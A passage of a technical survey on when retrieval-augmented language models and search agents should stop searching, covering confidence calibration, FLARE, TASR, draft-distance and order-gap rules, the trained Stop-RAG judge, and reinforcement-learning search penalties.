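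Coding agents show a similar bias. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated their chances of success on 100 programming tasks. On failed tasks, 62% of the estimates were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates on successful tasks were below 0.3. In a retrieval loop, such overconfidence would cause premature exits.

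A model's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to give an answer more than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness. The ratings of four models scored between 0.51 and 0.68 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibrated token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Stopping on stated confidence is therefore close to self-assessed stopping.

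The ratings can still help rank cases. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using them that way and recalibrating them before treating them as probabilities. It also quotes a survey which found that stated confidence becomes more inflated as the context grows. In a retrieval loop, the context usually grows every round. In one set of *TASR* runs, every rating was 5 by the fourth round. Some of that rise was justified, because answers rated 5 were right 44.2% of the time in round one and 64.3% in round five.

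### FLARE and token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used these probabilities to decide when to search. Their system, FLARE, drafts the next sentence of its answer without consulting new documents. It keeps the sentence if every token in it has a probability of at least a threshold $\theta$. Otherwise, it searches and rewrites the sentence using the results.

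Searching with the draft sentence could spread its errors. In one example from the FLARE paper, the model wrongly writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, and a search on that sentence may return misleading pages. FLARE therefore removes the low-probability words from the query, or has a model turn them into a question, such as which university Biden attended.

FLARE uses the probabilities to decide when to search, and it stops when the answer is complete. The probabilities did identify many searches that the system could skip. With text-davinci-003 on 2WikiMultihopQA, FLARE reached an exact match of 51.0%, compared with 39.4% for a single search, and accuracy stopped improving once the system searched for more than about 60% of its sentences. On StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that need common sense, accuracy fell when it searched for more than half of its sentences.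 FLARE brought no significant gain on two other datasets, one of short dialogue replies and one of long answers to open-ended questions.

### What a low probability can mean

Jiang and colleagues assumed that large models are well calibrated, so that a low probability often indicates missing knowledge. It can also indicate a choice between equally good wordings. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), a study of models' written reasoning, "Okay", "Alright" and "Just" are among the most frequent low-probability tokens. One such token is enough to start a search under FLARE's rule. If each token in a 20-token sentence independently had a 2% chance of falling below the threshold for a harmless reason, a third of sentences would trigger a needless search ($1 - 0.98^{20}$). Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *DioR* that low confidence in a token does not mean the text is false. They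 instead trained two classifiers to detect likely errors.

A model may also have learned a fact but fail to begin the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer, which corrected between a fifth and a half of their wrong answers on English questions with multi-token answers. The token gives away part of the answer, so a correction alone doesn't prove that the model had learned the fact, but the models also solved most of these questions when they could reason first. A judge that treats low probability as missing knowledge would start a search in such cases, when another attempt at reasoning might be enough.

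High probabilities can mislead too. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes small models that give wrong answers with a probability above 0.999 for each token. In one example, a model with half a billion parameters chose option D with almost no uncertainty, although the answer was B. Five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, was

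$$-0.4\log_2 0.4 - 3(0.2\log_2 0.2) = 1.92 \text{ bits},$$

where 0 would mean complete agreement. The samples must have come from different settings, because a token with a probability above 0.999 would otherwise appear almost every time. Sampling exposed the uncertainty here, but it requires several answers per round.

The first token of the answer is the most informative one to check. *On the Tip of the Tongue* found that uncertainty peaks there. For Llama-3.1 8B, uncertainty at that token predicted whether the answer was right nearly as well as the average uncertainty over the whole answer.

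### TASR: a repeated answer and a minimum probability

TASR, the Training-Free Adaptive Stopping Rule, combines answer stability with the probability gap at the first answer token. A search engine ranks the paragraphs once, using the question. Each round adds the next paragraph from that list and calls the model, which writes a short answer after the marker "Answer:". TASR runs at most five rounds.

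The program first computes the margin, $g_t = \ln p_1 - \ln p_2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two most likely candidates for the first token of the answer. A margin of 1 means the top candidate is about 2.7 times as likely as the second. On HotpotQA with Qwen 3.6-27B, the average margin was 6.71 for correct answers and 3.96 for wrong ones.

A calibration curve then converts the margin into a probability $\hat p_t$ that the answer is an exact match. The program fits the curve by isotonic regression, which sorts answers to 100 training questions by margin and finds the non-decreasing curve that best matches which answers were right. For example, if answers with margins near 3 were right 40% of the time and an equal number with margins near 4 were right only 30% of the time, the method merges the two groups and assigns 35% to both. Each round has its own curve because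 an answer with the same margin is more likely to be right after five paragraphs than after one.

If $a_t$ is the answer after normalization, the rule is

$$\text{stop at round } t \text{ if } a_t = a_{t-1} \text{ and } \hat p_t > 0.25.$$

It cannot stop before the second round, since the first has no earlier answer to match.

In one run, the task was to name the 1979 film of a Shakespeare play in which the poet who wrote "Whale Nation" played a main character.

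| Round | Paragraph added | Answer | Calibrated probability | Same as last round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heathcote Williams, the poet | Titus Andronicus | 0.30 | No earlier answer |
| 2 | The Tempest (1979 film) | The Tempest | 0.81 | No |
| 3 | Next in the list | The Tempest | 0.80 | Yes, so the run stops |

A rule that checked only whether the probability exceeded 0.25 would have returned "Titus Andronicus" after the first round. Because of the stability condition, the loop continued and read the paragraph that contained the answer, but it also ran a third round that changed nothing.

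The probability condition covers the opposite case, in which a wrong answer repeats. With the stability condition alone, about 3% of runs stopped on a repeated wrong answer before the needed paragraph arrived. Also requiring a probability above 0.25 let roughly half of these runs reach the right answer in later rounds.

### How much TASR gains

The main test ran three models on 300 questions from each of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, with ten paragraphs per question. The oracle stops at the first round with a correct answer.

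| Stopping rule | F1 | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 round | 35.29 | 1.00 |
| Always 3 rounds | 53.98 | 3.00 |
| TASR | 57.40 | 3.13 |
| Always 5 rounds | 60.52 | 5.00 |
| Oracle | 65.26 | 1.61 |

TASR kept about 95% of the five-round F1 with 63% of the calls. Without a judge, a developer could reach the same average of 3.13 calls per question by running five rounds on a random 6.5% of questions and three on the rest. F1 would then be about 54.4, roughly three points below TASR's. The oracle scored almost eight points higher than TASR with half as many calls, mainly because many answers were already right in the first round, when TASR can't stop.

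The average gain combines very different results for the three models. Compared with three fixed rounds, TASR raised F1 by 8.59 points for Gemma-4-31B, 1.46 for Qwen and 0.23 for Devstral, a 24-billion-parameter model. Gemma was the least accurate of the three but had the largest raw margins, and calibration corrected this mismatch. Its answers also changed more often, so part of its gain came from additional rounds. The gain was statistically clear in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset: Gemma on both datasets, and Qwen on HotpotQA, the combination used to select the rule.

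With the same threshold, the average gain fell to 0.68 points when a keyword search had to find paragraphs in much larger collections. Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, a capable and much larger open model, did about as well with TASR as with a well-chosen fixed cap of three rounds in seven of eight tests, and better in the other.

### Why stopping on any signal did worse

Stopping when any of several signals fired did not clearly beat three fixed rounds in the *TASR* experiments. They tested all 255 combinations of eight signals, including each signal alone, on Qwen's HotpotQA questions. The signals included answer stability, stated confidence, overlap between paragraphs, search scores and a second model's verdict on whether the evidence supported the answer. A second prompt added 63 rules. Only two of the 318 rules clearly beat three fixed rounds, and each used a single signal.

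Each signal, tuned separately, fired in about half of all rounds. The run ends the first time any signal fires. If two signals are independent, at least one fires in about 75% of rounds, so about 94% of runs would end within two rounds. Each added signal gives the loop another way to stop before it has the evidence it needs.

One added signal was a reranker, a model that scores how relevant a paragraph is to the question. Like the evaluator in Corrective RAG, it measures relevance and not whether the text is sufficient to answer the question, so it signaled a stop in the first round on nearly every question. Adding it as another reason to stop lowered F1 by 4 to 14 points.

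Requiring all signals to agree avoids this problem but soon stops helping, because the strictest condition then determines nearly every decision. When the search was extended to include the calibrated margin, TASR's two conditions were the best of 381 rules. A search that large can produce a winner by chance, so the results on the other models and datasets are better evidence for the rule.

### Why better calibration did not give a better rule

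Replacing TASR's separate calibration curves with a single curve for all rounds slightly improved the Brier score, from 0.195 to 0.192, but made the stopping rule worse, lowering its F1 from 59.0 to 57.9. These figures are averages over 18 combinations of model, dataset and prompt.

The Brier score penalizes errors at every probability, but the stopping rule depends only on whether the estimate is above or below 0.25. If an answer's true chance of being right is 0.90 and the curve gives 0.70, the expected Brier score rises by $(0.90 - 0.70)^2 = 0.04$, but the decision stays the same. If the true chance is 0.30 and the curve gives 0.20, the score rises by only 0.01, but the decision changes. A curve can therefore have a better Brier score than another and still put more estimates on the wrong side of the threshold.

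*TASR* recommends choosing the calibration method by how well the resulting stopping rule performs. That comparison should also hold the number of calls fixed, because a calibration curve that makes the loop run longer usually raises F1.

### Where TASR applies

The tests in *TASR* used a fixed ranked list, with no new queries during the run. In the Lost Gravity example, a ranking based on the question may never reach the page about Mack Rides, and no stopping rule can fix that. *TASR* did not test loops that write their own queries, where a repeated answer may mean only that the latest query failed.

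The rule also depends on answers being short and in a fixed format. Confidence in the first token is weak evidence of confidence in a long answer, and sometimes even in a short one. For the question about the Earl of Exeter's grandfather, the right answer and the most likely wrong one both begin with "John Cecil", so the model can be almost certain of the first token but still uncertain whether the answer is the 5th or 6th Earl.

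Finally, the program needs the token probabilities. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) names OpenAI and DeepSeek as vendors that provide them through an API, but Kumaran notes that for many widely used models, stated confidence is the only measure available. Without probabilities, a developer could still use the stability condition, but would lose the protection against repeated wrong answers.

### The distance between drafts

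Checking for an identical answer doesn't work for long text, because two drafts can have the same meaning in different words. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, measures how far the meaning moves instead. One model writes a draft, another criticizes it, and the first revises it. A small embedding model turns each draft into a vector $e_t$ of 384 numbers, and the program computes

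$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1}).$$

Identical vectors have a distance of 0, and the maximum is 2. The loop stops when the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, or after six rounds.

One question was whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera. The distances in rounds two to four were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped after the fourth draft. Meanwhile, the drafts grew from 16 words to 162. The distance does not measure whether the answer is right, and two long drafts with opposite answers could still be close together.

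Shrivastava proves that the loop always ends. The proof uses only the six-round cap, which no other setting can switch off, so it would hold for any signal. Shrivastava withdrew an earlier claim that the drafts must converge to a unique final text, because nothing guarantees that each revision is smaller than the last, and now conjectures only that the distances between successive drafts shrink on average. They did in the test, but the distance fell at every step in only about 5% of runs, so the rule waits for two small distances.

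The test used 60 HotpotQA questions and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The same model graded the drafts from 0 to 1, combining four measures of answer and evidence quality. The score with six rounds was 0.670.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 round | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always 3 rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
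| Draft distance | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| All signals, including a quality score each round | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Oracle | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The distance rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but a fixed limit of three rounds saved more. Since 80% of all distances were below 0.06, the rule acted much like a cap of about four rounds. Returning the first draft used the fewest tokens and had the highest score of any practical rule, although its lead could be due to chance. The rule with a quality score stopped earlier than the distance rule but used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, because it called the grader every round.

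The oracle's lead suggests that some drafts were much better than others, but part of it comes from picking the highest of six noisy scores, which would exceed the average even if all six drafts were equally good. The documents also stayed the same throughout each run, so the test concerns revision and gives little evidence about whether another search would have helped.

### The order-gap

Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues propose a different test of convergence in *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (May 2026). They divide each round into two operations. Expansion, $P_e$, adds a new piece of evidence $e$ to the state. Consolidation, $Q$, tidies what is already there, for example by resolving contradictions and merging duplicate claims. The state $\theta$ is a graph of claims, partial answers and open questions, encoded as a vector. The order-gap is the distance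 between the results of performing the operations in the two possible orders:

$$\Omega(\theta; e) = \lVert Q(P_e(\theta)) - P_e(Q(\theta)) \rVert.$$

Suppose a system holds two conflicting claims about who built a roller coaster, and a new page supports the less likely one. If the system resolves the conflict before reading the page, it may discard a claim it would otherwise have kept. The order matters, so the gap between the results of the two orders is large. The loop stops when the average gap over the last few rounds falls below a threshold.

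Guha and colleagues illustrate the rule with an invented system that has just two numbers, confidence $c$ and uncertainty $u$. Evidence of relevance $\alpha$ raises $c$ by $\alpha(1-c)$, and consolidation multiplies $u$ by $0.9(1-c)$. The gap then works out as

$$\Omega = 0.9\,\alpha\,(1-c)\,u.$$

The system starts at $c = 0.20$ and $u = 0.80$ and receives five items of evidence, with relevance 0.05, 0.35, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05. With a two-round average and a threshold of 0.025, it stops after the fourth item, when $c$ is 0.718. The fifth would have raised $c$ only to 0.732.

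A different order of evidence gives a much worse result. If two items with relevance 0.05 come first, the gaps are 0.029 and 0.019. Their average, 0.024, is below the threshold, so the system stops after two items with $c$ at only 0.278 and never reads the relevant ones. The gap is small because the evidence was irrelevant, not because the answer had settled. Guha and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which the search never reaches the relevant evidence and the gap stays near zero throughout.

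They also state that a small gap does not bound the error of the answer. Their theorem gives a condition under which, near a settled state, the gap cannot vanish merely because terms in the formula cancel. The theorem does not show that the system is near such a state.

*Consolidation-Expansion Operator Mechanics* (Guha, 2026) makes stronger assumptions to prove the stronger result that the system stops within a distance $\varepsilon/\mu$ of the settled state $\theta^*$. This holds if new evidence never moves the system away from $\theta^*$ and the threshold $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The proof also assumes that consolidation brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor, and that expansion does not undo this. Finally, the expected gap must be at least $\mu$ times the distance to $\theta^*$, at least near $\theta^*$.

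This guarantee concerns the settled state, not whether the answer is true. In this noise-free case, $\theta^*$ depends only on the consolidation step, so the system reaches the same end point whatever documents it reads. That is odd for a retrieval system, whose answer should depend on the documents. With noise, evidence can shift the end point, but the guarantee is weaker. Guha also proves that the gap can miss some errors. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, where one component chooses actions and another scores them, the gap cannot detect errors in the choice of actions unless the designer adds a term linking the two components.

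Neither paper reports a test of its stopping rule on a language model, and the examples in both are mathematical. In practice, the program would have to run each round's operations in both orders, which adds model calls wherever a model performs them. Random variation between calls could also produce a gap between the two results even when the state has settled.

### Stable but wrong

How much a repeated answer reveals depends on how often wrong answers repeat. Let $p$ be the chance that the current answer is right, $r$ the chance that a right answer repeats in the next round, and $w$ the chance that a wrong one does. After a repeat, the chance that the answer is right is

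$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)w}.$$

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right ($p = 0.5$) and right answers repeat 95% of the time ($r = 0.95$). A repeat raises the chance that the answer is right to 90% if wrong answers repeat 10% of the time, but only to 61% if they repeat 60% of the time. If wrong answers repeat as often as right ones, the chance stays at 50%.

Wrong answers are especially likely to repeat when the new evidence is irrelevant. In the Lost Gravity example, suppose the model names the wrong country from memory and the next search returns another page about the roller coaster. Nothing on that page contradicts the answer, so the model will probably give it again. If the model also assigns it a high probability, the answer meets both of TASR's conditions and the loop stops.

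Asking the model several times within a round may not reveal the error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same across the model's standard output and 15 further random samples. Any rule that relies on agreement will accept such an answer.

A sufficiency judge could still reject a repeated answer, and the program could limit the number of judge calls by making them only after an answer has repeated. But the judge would need to be reliable. One signal in *TASR* was a model's verdict on whether the evidence supported the answer, and it was less than half as good at separating right answers from wrong ones on new questions as on the training questions.

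## Judges trained to predict the value of another round

A judge can assess the current answer correctly and still make the wrong decision, because the decision also depends on whether another round would improve the answer. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right now and would have a 35% chance after another search, the judge should stop. If the chance would rise from 70% to 90%, the judge should continue. A judge that stops whenever the current chance exceeds 60% would wrongly continue in the first case and wrongly stop in the second.

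*Stop-RAG* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2025) describes two ways a judge that looks only at the present answer can err in retrieval. A search may have found every needed fact along with many irrelevant documents that weaken the answer. The judge sees a weak answer and continues, and the next search adds more irrelevant documents. In other cases an early answer looks finished, and the judge stops before the search finds a document that would have improved it.

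### Optimal stopping

Optimal stopping is the branch of mathematics that deals with such decisions. Let $r(z_t)$ be the expected score of an answer written from state $z_t$, and let $c$ be the cost of a round in the same units. The value of the state is then

$$V(z_t) = \max\{\,r(z_t),\; \mathbb{E}[V(z_{t+1}) \mid z_t] - c\,\},$$

and at the round cap it is simply $r(z_T)$. The system should stop as soon as the value of stopping, $r(z_t)$, is at least the expected value of continuing. That expected value assumes good decisions in later rounds too, so it includes the option of stopping after the next round or going further.

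A simpler rule is to look only one round ahead. *Learning When to Think* (2026), which concerns how long a reinforcement-learning agent should compute before it acts, proves that this is enough if no step brings a larger gain than the one before it, because once a step's gain doesn't justify its computation, no later step's gain will. Multi-hop questions often don't meet this condition. In the question about the currency used where Billy Giles died, learning that Belfast is in Northern Ireland may not improve the answer, but the search for the currency depends on it. A judge that looked one round ahead would predict no gain and stop.

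### How Stop-RAG gets its training data

Stop-RAG, from October 2025, trains a judge to estimate the value of stopping and the value of continuing. Park and colleagues built a pipeline for it that runs for at most ten rounds. In each round, Llama-3.1-8B writes a follow-up query, a search returns ten documents, a reranker keeps the best one, and Llama writes an intermediate answer. The judge then chooses whether to stop or continue.

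The formal definition of the state includes every query, document and intermediate answer so far, along with the correct answer, which is unavailable when the judge is in use. The judge itself receives only the question and the retrieved documents. It is a small text-reading model, DeBERTa-v3-large, with two added outputs that estimate the score from stopping and the score from continuing. Because it needs only text, it also works with closed models that don't expose their token probabilities.

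To collect training data, the program runs every question for all ten rounds, because stopping early would leave no data on later rounds. After each round, Llama writes eight answers from the material so far, for a total of 80 per training question. The average F1 of each set of eight is the reward for stopping at that round. Unlike TRIO's labels, this average keeps the states from which the model is sometimes right.

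Park and colleagues discard states in which the current score and all later scores are zero, because these states give no useful signal about which action is better. The judge therefore gets no training examples of hopeless searches, which the system ought to abandon. The reward also includes no penalty for each round ($c = 0$). As a result, Stop-RAG learns to stop where more text would lower the score, and any reduction in searches is a by-product. A developer who also wants fewer searches could subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each round.

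### The target for continuing

The training target for stopping is the measured score. The target for continuing is harder to define, because continuing leads to several possible stopping points. Stop-RAG uses a method called Q(λ), in which a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the target depends on recorded scores rather than the judge's own estimates.

At $\lambda = 1$, the target is the best score the recorded run reached in any later round. Suppose the cap is four rounds, and the run scores 0.3 if stopped after round 1, 0.2 after round 2, 0.8 after round 3 and 0.5 after round 4.

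| After round | Score for stopping | Target for continuing | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Stop |
| 4 | 0.5 | | Round cap reached |

A judge that had learned these values would stop after round 3, while one that looked only one round ahead would stop after round 1, because the score drops in round 2.

For smaller $\lambda$, the target after round $t$ is a weighted average:

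$$\hat Q^{\lambda}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-t-1}\lambda^{n-1}\hat Q^{(n)}_t + \lambda^{T-t-1}\hat Q^{(T-t)}_t.$$

Each $\hat Q^{(n)}_t$ in the sum is the maximum of the recorded scores for the next $n-1$ rounds and the judge's two estimates for the $n$th round. The last term uses only recorded scores.

In the example, suppose the judge currently estimates 0.25 for stopping and 0.60 for continuing after round 2, and 0.65 and 0.55 after round 3. For round 1, $\hat Q^{(1)}$ is then 0.60, $\hat Q^{(2)}$ is 0.65 and $\hat Q^{(3)}$ is the recorded best, 0.80. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the target is

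$$0.9\,(0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.65) + 0.01 \times 0.80 \approx 0.61,$$

which comes almost entirely from the judge's estimates for the next round. Park and colleagues start training at $\lambda = 1$, when the estimates are still poor, and lower it gradually to 0.1.

### Hindsight in the target

The best later score on a recorded run is known only after the run ends, so a live judge has to choose without it. Suppose two rounds remain, each equally likely to lead to a score of 0.2 or 0.8, and nothing in the documents shows which score an answer would get. The better of the two scores averages 0.65 ($0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2$), but a live judge gets 0.5 on average whichever round it picks. If stopping now scores 0.6, the judge should stop, but a judge trained at $\lambda = 1$ would continue because it would have learned a value of 0.65 for continuing.

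Noise also inflates the target, as it inflated the score of Shrivastava's oracle, because early in a ten-round run the target is the highest of up to nine noisy scores. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces this inflation because the target then depends less on the highest score in one run and more on the judge's estimate for the next state, which averages over many similar states.

In use, Stop-RAG stops only if its estimated value of stopping exceeds its estimated value of continuing by a margin tuned on 1,000 validation questions. A negative margin would let it stop even when its estimate for continuing is slightly higher, which can partly offset the overvaluation.

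*STARE* (2026), which trains a stopping policy for agents that search long videos, avoids hindsight in a different way. It starts from an existing policy and estimates the average result of continuing and then following that policy. The new policy stops wherever stopping now is at least as good, and the procedure repeats. In the example with two rounds left, continuing would have an estimated value of 0.5, the score a real policy would get. *STARE* proves that this step, done exactly, never makes the average result worse. Recorded runs are enough for these estimates, because stopping a run doesn't change what came before.

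### Results in Stop-RAG's own pipeline

Park and colleagues compared the trained judge with a fixed ten rounds and with a prompted judge. For the prompted judge, they had Llama analyse whether the information was sufficient and then choose to stop or continue. They tested on 1,000 questions from each dataset.

| | Ten rounds | Prompted judge | Stop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, exact match (%) | 34.5 | 34.2 | 36.8 |
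| MuSiQue, average rounds | 10.0 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| MuSiQue, document recall (%) | 68.2 | 64.5 | 66.5 |
| MuSiQue, document precision (%) | 17.4 | 31.6 | 22.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match (%) | 64.9 | 64.9 | 68.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, average rounds | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| HotpotQA, exact match (%) | 51.0 | 51.4 | 52.4 |

Recall is the share of needed documents that the search found, and precision is the share of retrieved documents that were needed. On MuSiQue, running ten rounds gave the highest recall but fewer correct answers than Stop-RAG, which suggests that the extra documents hurt accuracy. The prompted judge had the highest precision but missed more of the needed documents.

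The 2WikiMultihopQA result is better evidence than the MuSiQue result that Stop-RAG stops at the right time. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Stop-RAG used almost the same number of rounds as the prompted judge and answered 33 more questions correctly. On MuSiQue, it ran a full round longer on average, so part of its lead there may come from the additional searching. The fixed baseline always ran ten rounds, so it is unclear whether a cap of eight or nine would have done as well.

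Park and colleagues also tried other training targets on MuSiQue. Keeping $\lambda$ at either 1 or 0 gave 36.0%, eight questions below the full method, so the choice of $\lambda$ mattered little. They also tried a binary target, which labelled a state "stop" if the score for stopping was higher than the best later score, and "continue" otherwise. It gave only 33.3%, less than always running ten rounds.

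This binary target also depends on future results, so its poor performance doesn't show that judges of the present answer are worse. It probably did poorly because it discards the size of the difference in score between stopping and continuing. A state where stopping scores 0.50 and continuing scores 0.51 gets the same label as one where they score 0 and 1, although a mistake in the first case lowers the score by only 0.01. Hindsight and noise can also flip the label in close cases.

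*TASR* criticizes learned stopping policies, including Stop-RAG, as less transparent than a simple rule and likely to need retraining for new models or tasks. Stop-RAG's training scores, like SIM-RAG's labels, come from one model's answers, and a stronger model might answer correctly despite clutter that leads Llama-3.1-8B to make mistakes.

### CoRAG and a judge that did not help

Park and colleagues also attached Stop-RAG to CoRAG, a system from January 2025 whose model has learned to search in steps. In *Chain-of-Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with questions paired only with final answers. They had Llama-3.1-8B generate several chains of sub-questions and sub-answers for each question, and kept the chain that made the correct answer most probable. They then trained the same model to write the next sub-question, the sub-answer and the final answer.

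CoRAG normally runs for a fixed number of steps. Going from one step to six raised its exact-match score from 18.6% to 27.7% on MuSiQue and from 50.1% to 54.4% on HotpotQA, though later steps added less.

Stop-RAG made very little difference with CoRAG. Compared with always running ten steps, exact match rose from 30.9% to 31.5% on MuSiQue and from 65.3% to 65.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA, but fell from 55.0% to 54.7% on HotpotQA. These are changes of three to six questions out of 1,000 and could all be due to chance.

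Park and colleagues suggest that training on fixed-length chains made CoRAG's model better at ignoring irrelevant documents, so it gains less from stopping early. HotpotQA also has the broadest document collection of the three, which makes needed pages harder to find and additional searches more useful. They did not test either explanation. If the first is right, training the answering model to ignore irrelevant documents can partly replace a stopping judge, at least where searches take little compute.

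Wang and colleagues had already tried teaching CoRAG to stop. After each step, the model answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the information was sufficient. The training label was "Yes" once the chain included the point at which the correct answer had been most probable. The label therefore marked the best stopping point in hindsight, even though the prompt was worded as a question about sufficiency. On MuSiQue, this saved tokens but lowered accuracy.

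*HepUKE* (2026), a system for physics analysis, predicts how much the next round will change a small model's beliefs about the answer. It can learn to do this without reference answers, by comparing the beliefs before and after each round. Its controller combines the prediction with the stability of past beliefs, the round number and the search cost, and cannot stop before the second round. However, a change in beliefs may not be an improvement, because a page with a false birthplace could change them as much as a page with the right one.

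### Search-R1: stopping as a learned action

A search agent trained by reinforcement learning needs no separate judge. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a model reasons in text and then writes either a query between search markers or an answer between answer markers. If it writes a query, the program inserts the results and the model continues until it writes an answer, which ends the run. If the model writes neither, the program adds a sentence telling it to rethink. The program also ends any run that reaches a limit on the number of actions without an answer.

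Training repeats such runs and makes the choices in successful ones more likely. The only reward comes at the end, for an exact match on the final answer. Jin and colleagues mostly used PPO, an algorithm in which a second network predicts the final reward from each point in the run. That prediction resembles Stop-RAG's value estimates, but PPO uses it only during training. The finished agent writes one marker or the other by learned tendency, without an explicit value to compare with a threshold.

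With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the method averaged 43.1% exact match over seven datasets, compared with 30.4% for a single search with the same model. On MuSiQue, it scored 19.6%, compared with 5.8%. Training updates had to exclude the retrieved text because the model had not written it. When the text was included, the average fell to 34.3%.

The number of searches rose during training, as expected from the reward. A run that finds the answer after two searches and one that finds it after four both earn 1, so the reward doesn't favour the shorter run. A run that stops too early and answers wrongly earns 0. If another search occasionally helps and rarely hurts, the agent learns to make it. This fits Luo's finding that Search-R1 often searches when it could already answer correctly.

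Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, saw the same behavior develop when they trained an agent on answer quality alone. By step 50, the agent searched on almost every question. The share of searches it made after it already had enough evidence kept rising and approached 50%.

### Why a fixed penalty can fail

The obvious remedy is to charge for each search, which is what the theory of optimal stopping recommends. MMSearch-R1, an agent that answers questions about images, multiplies the reward for a correct answer by 0.9 if the run used any search. If the agent is right with probability $p_0$ without searching and $p_1$ with it, searching pays when

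$$0.9\,p_1 > p_0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p_1 - p_0 > 0.1\,p_1.$$

An agent that is right 80% of the time after searching should search only if searching raises its chance of being right by more than eight percentage points. This rule makes sense if avoiding a search is worth losing eight points of accuracy.

Such penalties have often taught agents to search too little. When Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty, the agent was less accurate than one trained without it, and training collapsed around step 250 as the number of searches dropped sharply. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) tested the 0.9 discount and warns that penalties alone can produce a "tool-shy" agent.

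Timing explains part of this. Early in training, the agent writes poor queries and uses the results poorly, so searching may raise its chance of answering correctly only from 15% to 16%. With the discount, answering from memory then earns more reward on average, so the agent stops searching and never learns that good searches could have raised that chance to 45%. The right amount of searching also changes as the agent learns. In Tang and colleagues' runs, the share of questions answerable without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

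Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TAR*, found another cause in GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. GRPO runs the same question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight runs on a question are right, four of them searched, and each of those four pays a penalty $\beta$. The average reward is $1 - \beta/2$ and the standard deviation is $\beta/2$, so the runs that searched get

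$$\frac{(1-\beta) - (1-\beta/2)}{\beta/2} = -1,$$

and the others get +1. The penalty cancels out. Cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 discourages searching just as strongly in this group, unless the penalty is so small that a stabilizing constant in the formula takes over.

The searches may well have been unnecessary on that question, since the other four runs succeeded without them. But every question updates the same model, so it can also learn to skip searches on questions that need them. In groups that mix right and wrong answers, correctness dominates, and reducing the penalty does reduce its effect.

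### Penalizing only some searches

Much of the 2026 work therefore tries to penalize only unnecessary searches. Tang and colleagues run the agent on each training question both with and without access to search. If at least two runs succeed without search, they penalize every search on that question. If no runs succeed without search but some succeed with it, they penalize only searches beyond the fewest used in any successful run. They apply the penalty only to fully correct answers, and only after accuracy has stopped improving without the penalty.

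With Qwen2.5-3B, the resulting agent averaged 45.8% accuracy over seven datasets with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 41.2% and 1.47 for Search-R1. Applying the penalty from the start lowered accuracy to 40.9%, which supports the explanation about timing. On Natural Questions, Tang and colleagues' agent searched less than the HiPRAG agent but was also less accurate, scoring 43.6% with 0.72 searches per question, compared with 52.5% and 1.39 for HiPRAG.

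Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSearch*, measure the needed depth within a single run. After every search, the agent writes an intermediate answer, and the first correct one marks the sufficient depth $t_c$. Each search up to that point earns about $0.4/t_c - 0.05$, so together they earn

$$t_c\left(\frac{0.4}{t_c} - 0.05\right) = 0.4 - 0.05\,t_c,$$

which is 0.35 for one search and 0.25 for three. Each later search costs 0.1. With Qwen2.5-3B, removing this part of the reward raised the average from 1.36 searches to 3.28 and slightly lowered exact match, from 44.3% to 43.3%.

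The number of rounds needed also depends on the model. When Sun and colleagues fixed the number of searches on Bamboogle, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with two and the 14-billion-parameter model with three, and both got worse with more. The 3-billion-parameter model kept improving up to the largest number tested.

Both methods again rely on hindsight, which here encourages stopping too early. In Tang and colleagues' method, one lucky guess after a single search sets the minimum for the whole group at one search. If four runs stop after one search and each has a 10% chance of guessing right, at least one succeeds 34% of the time ($1 - 0.9^4$). The careful runs are then penalized for searches that most runs would have needed. Sun and colleagues' method marks the searches after a lucky intermediate answer as excessive.

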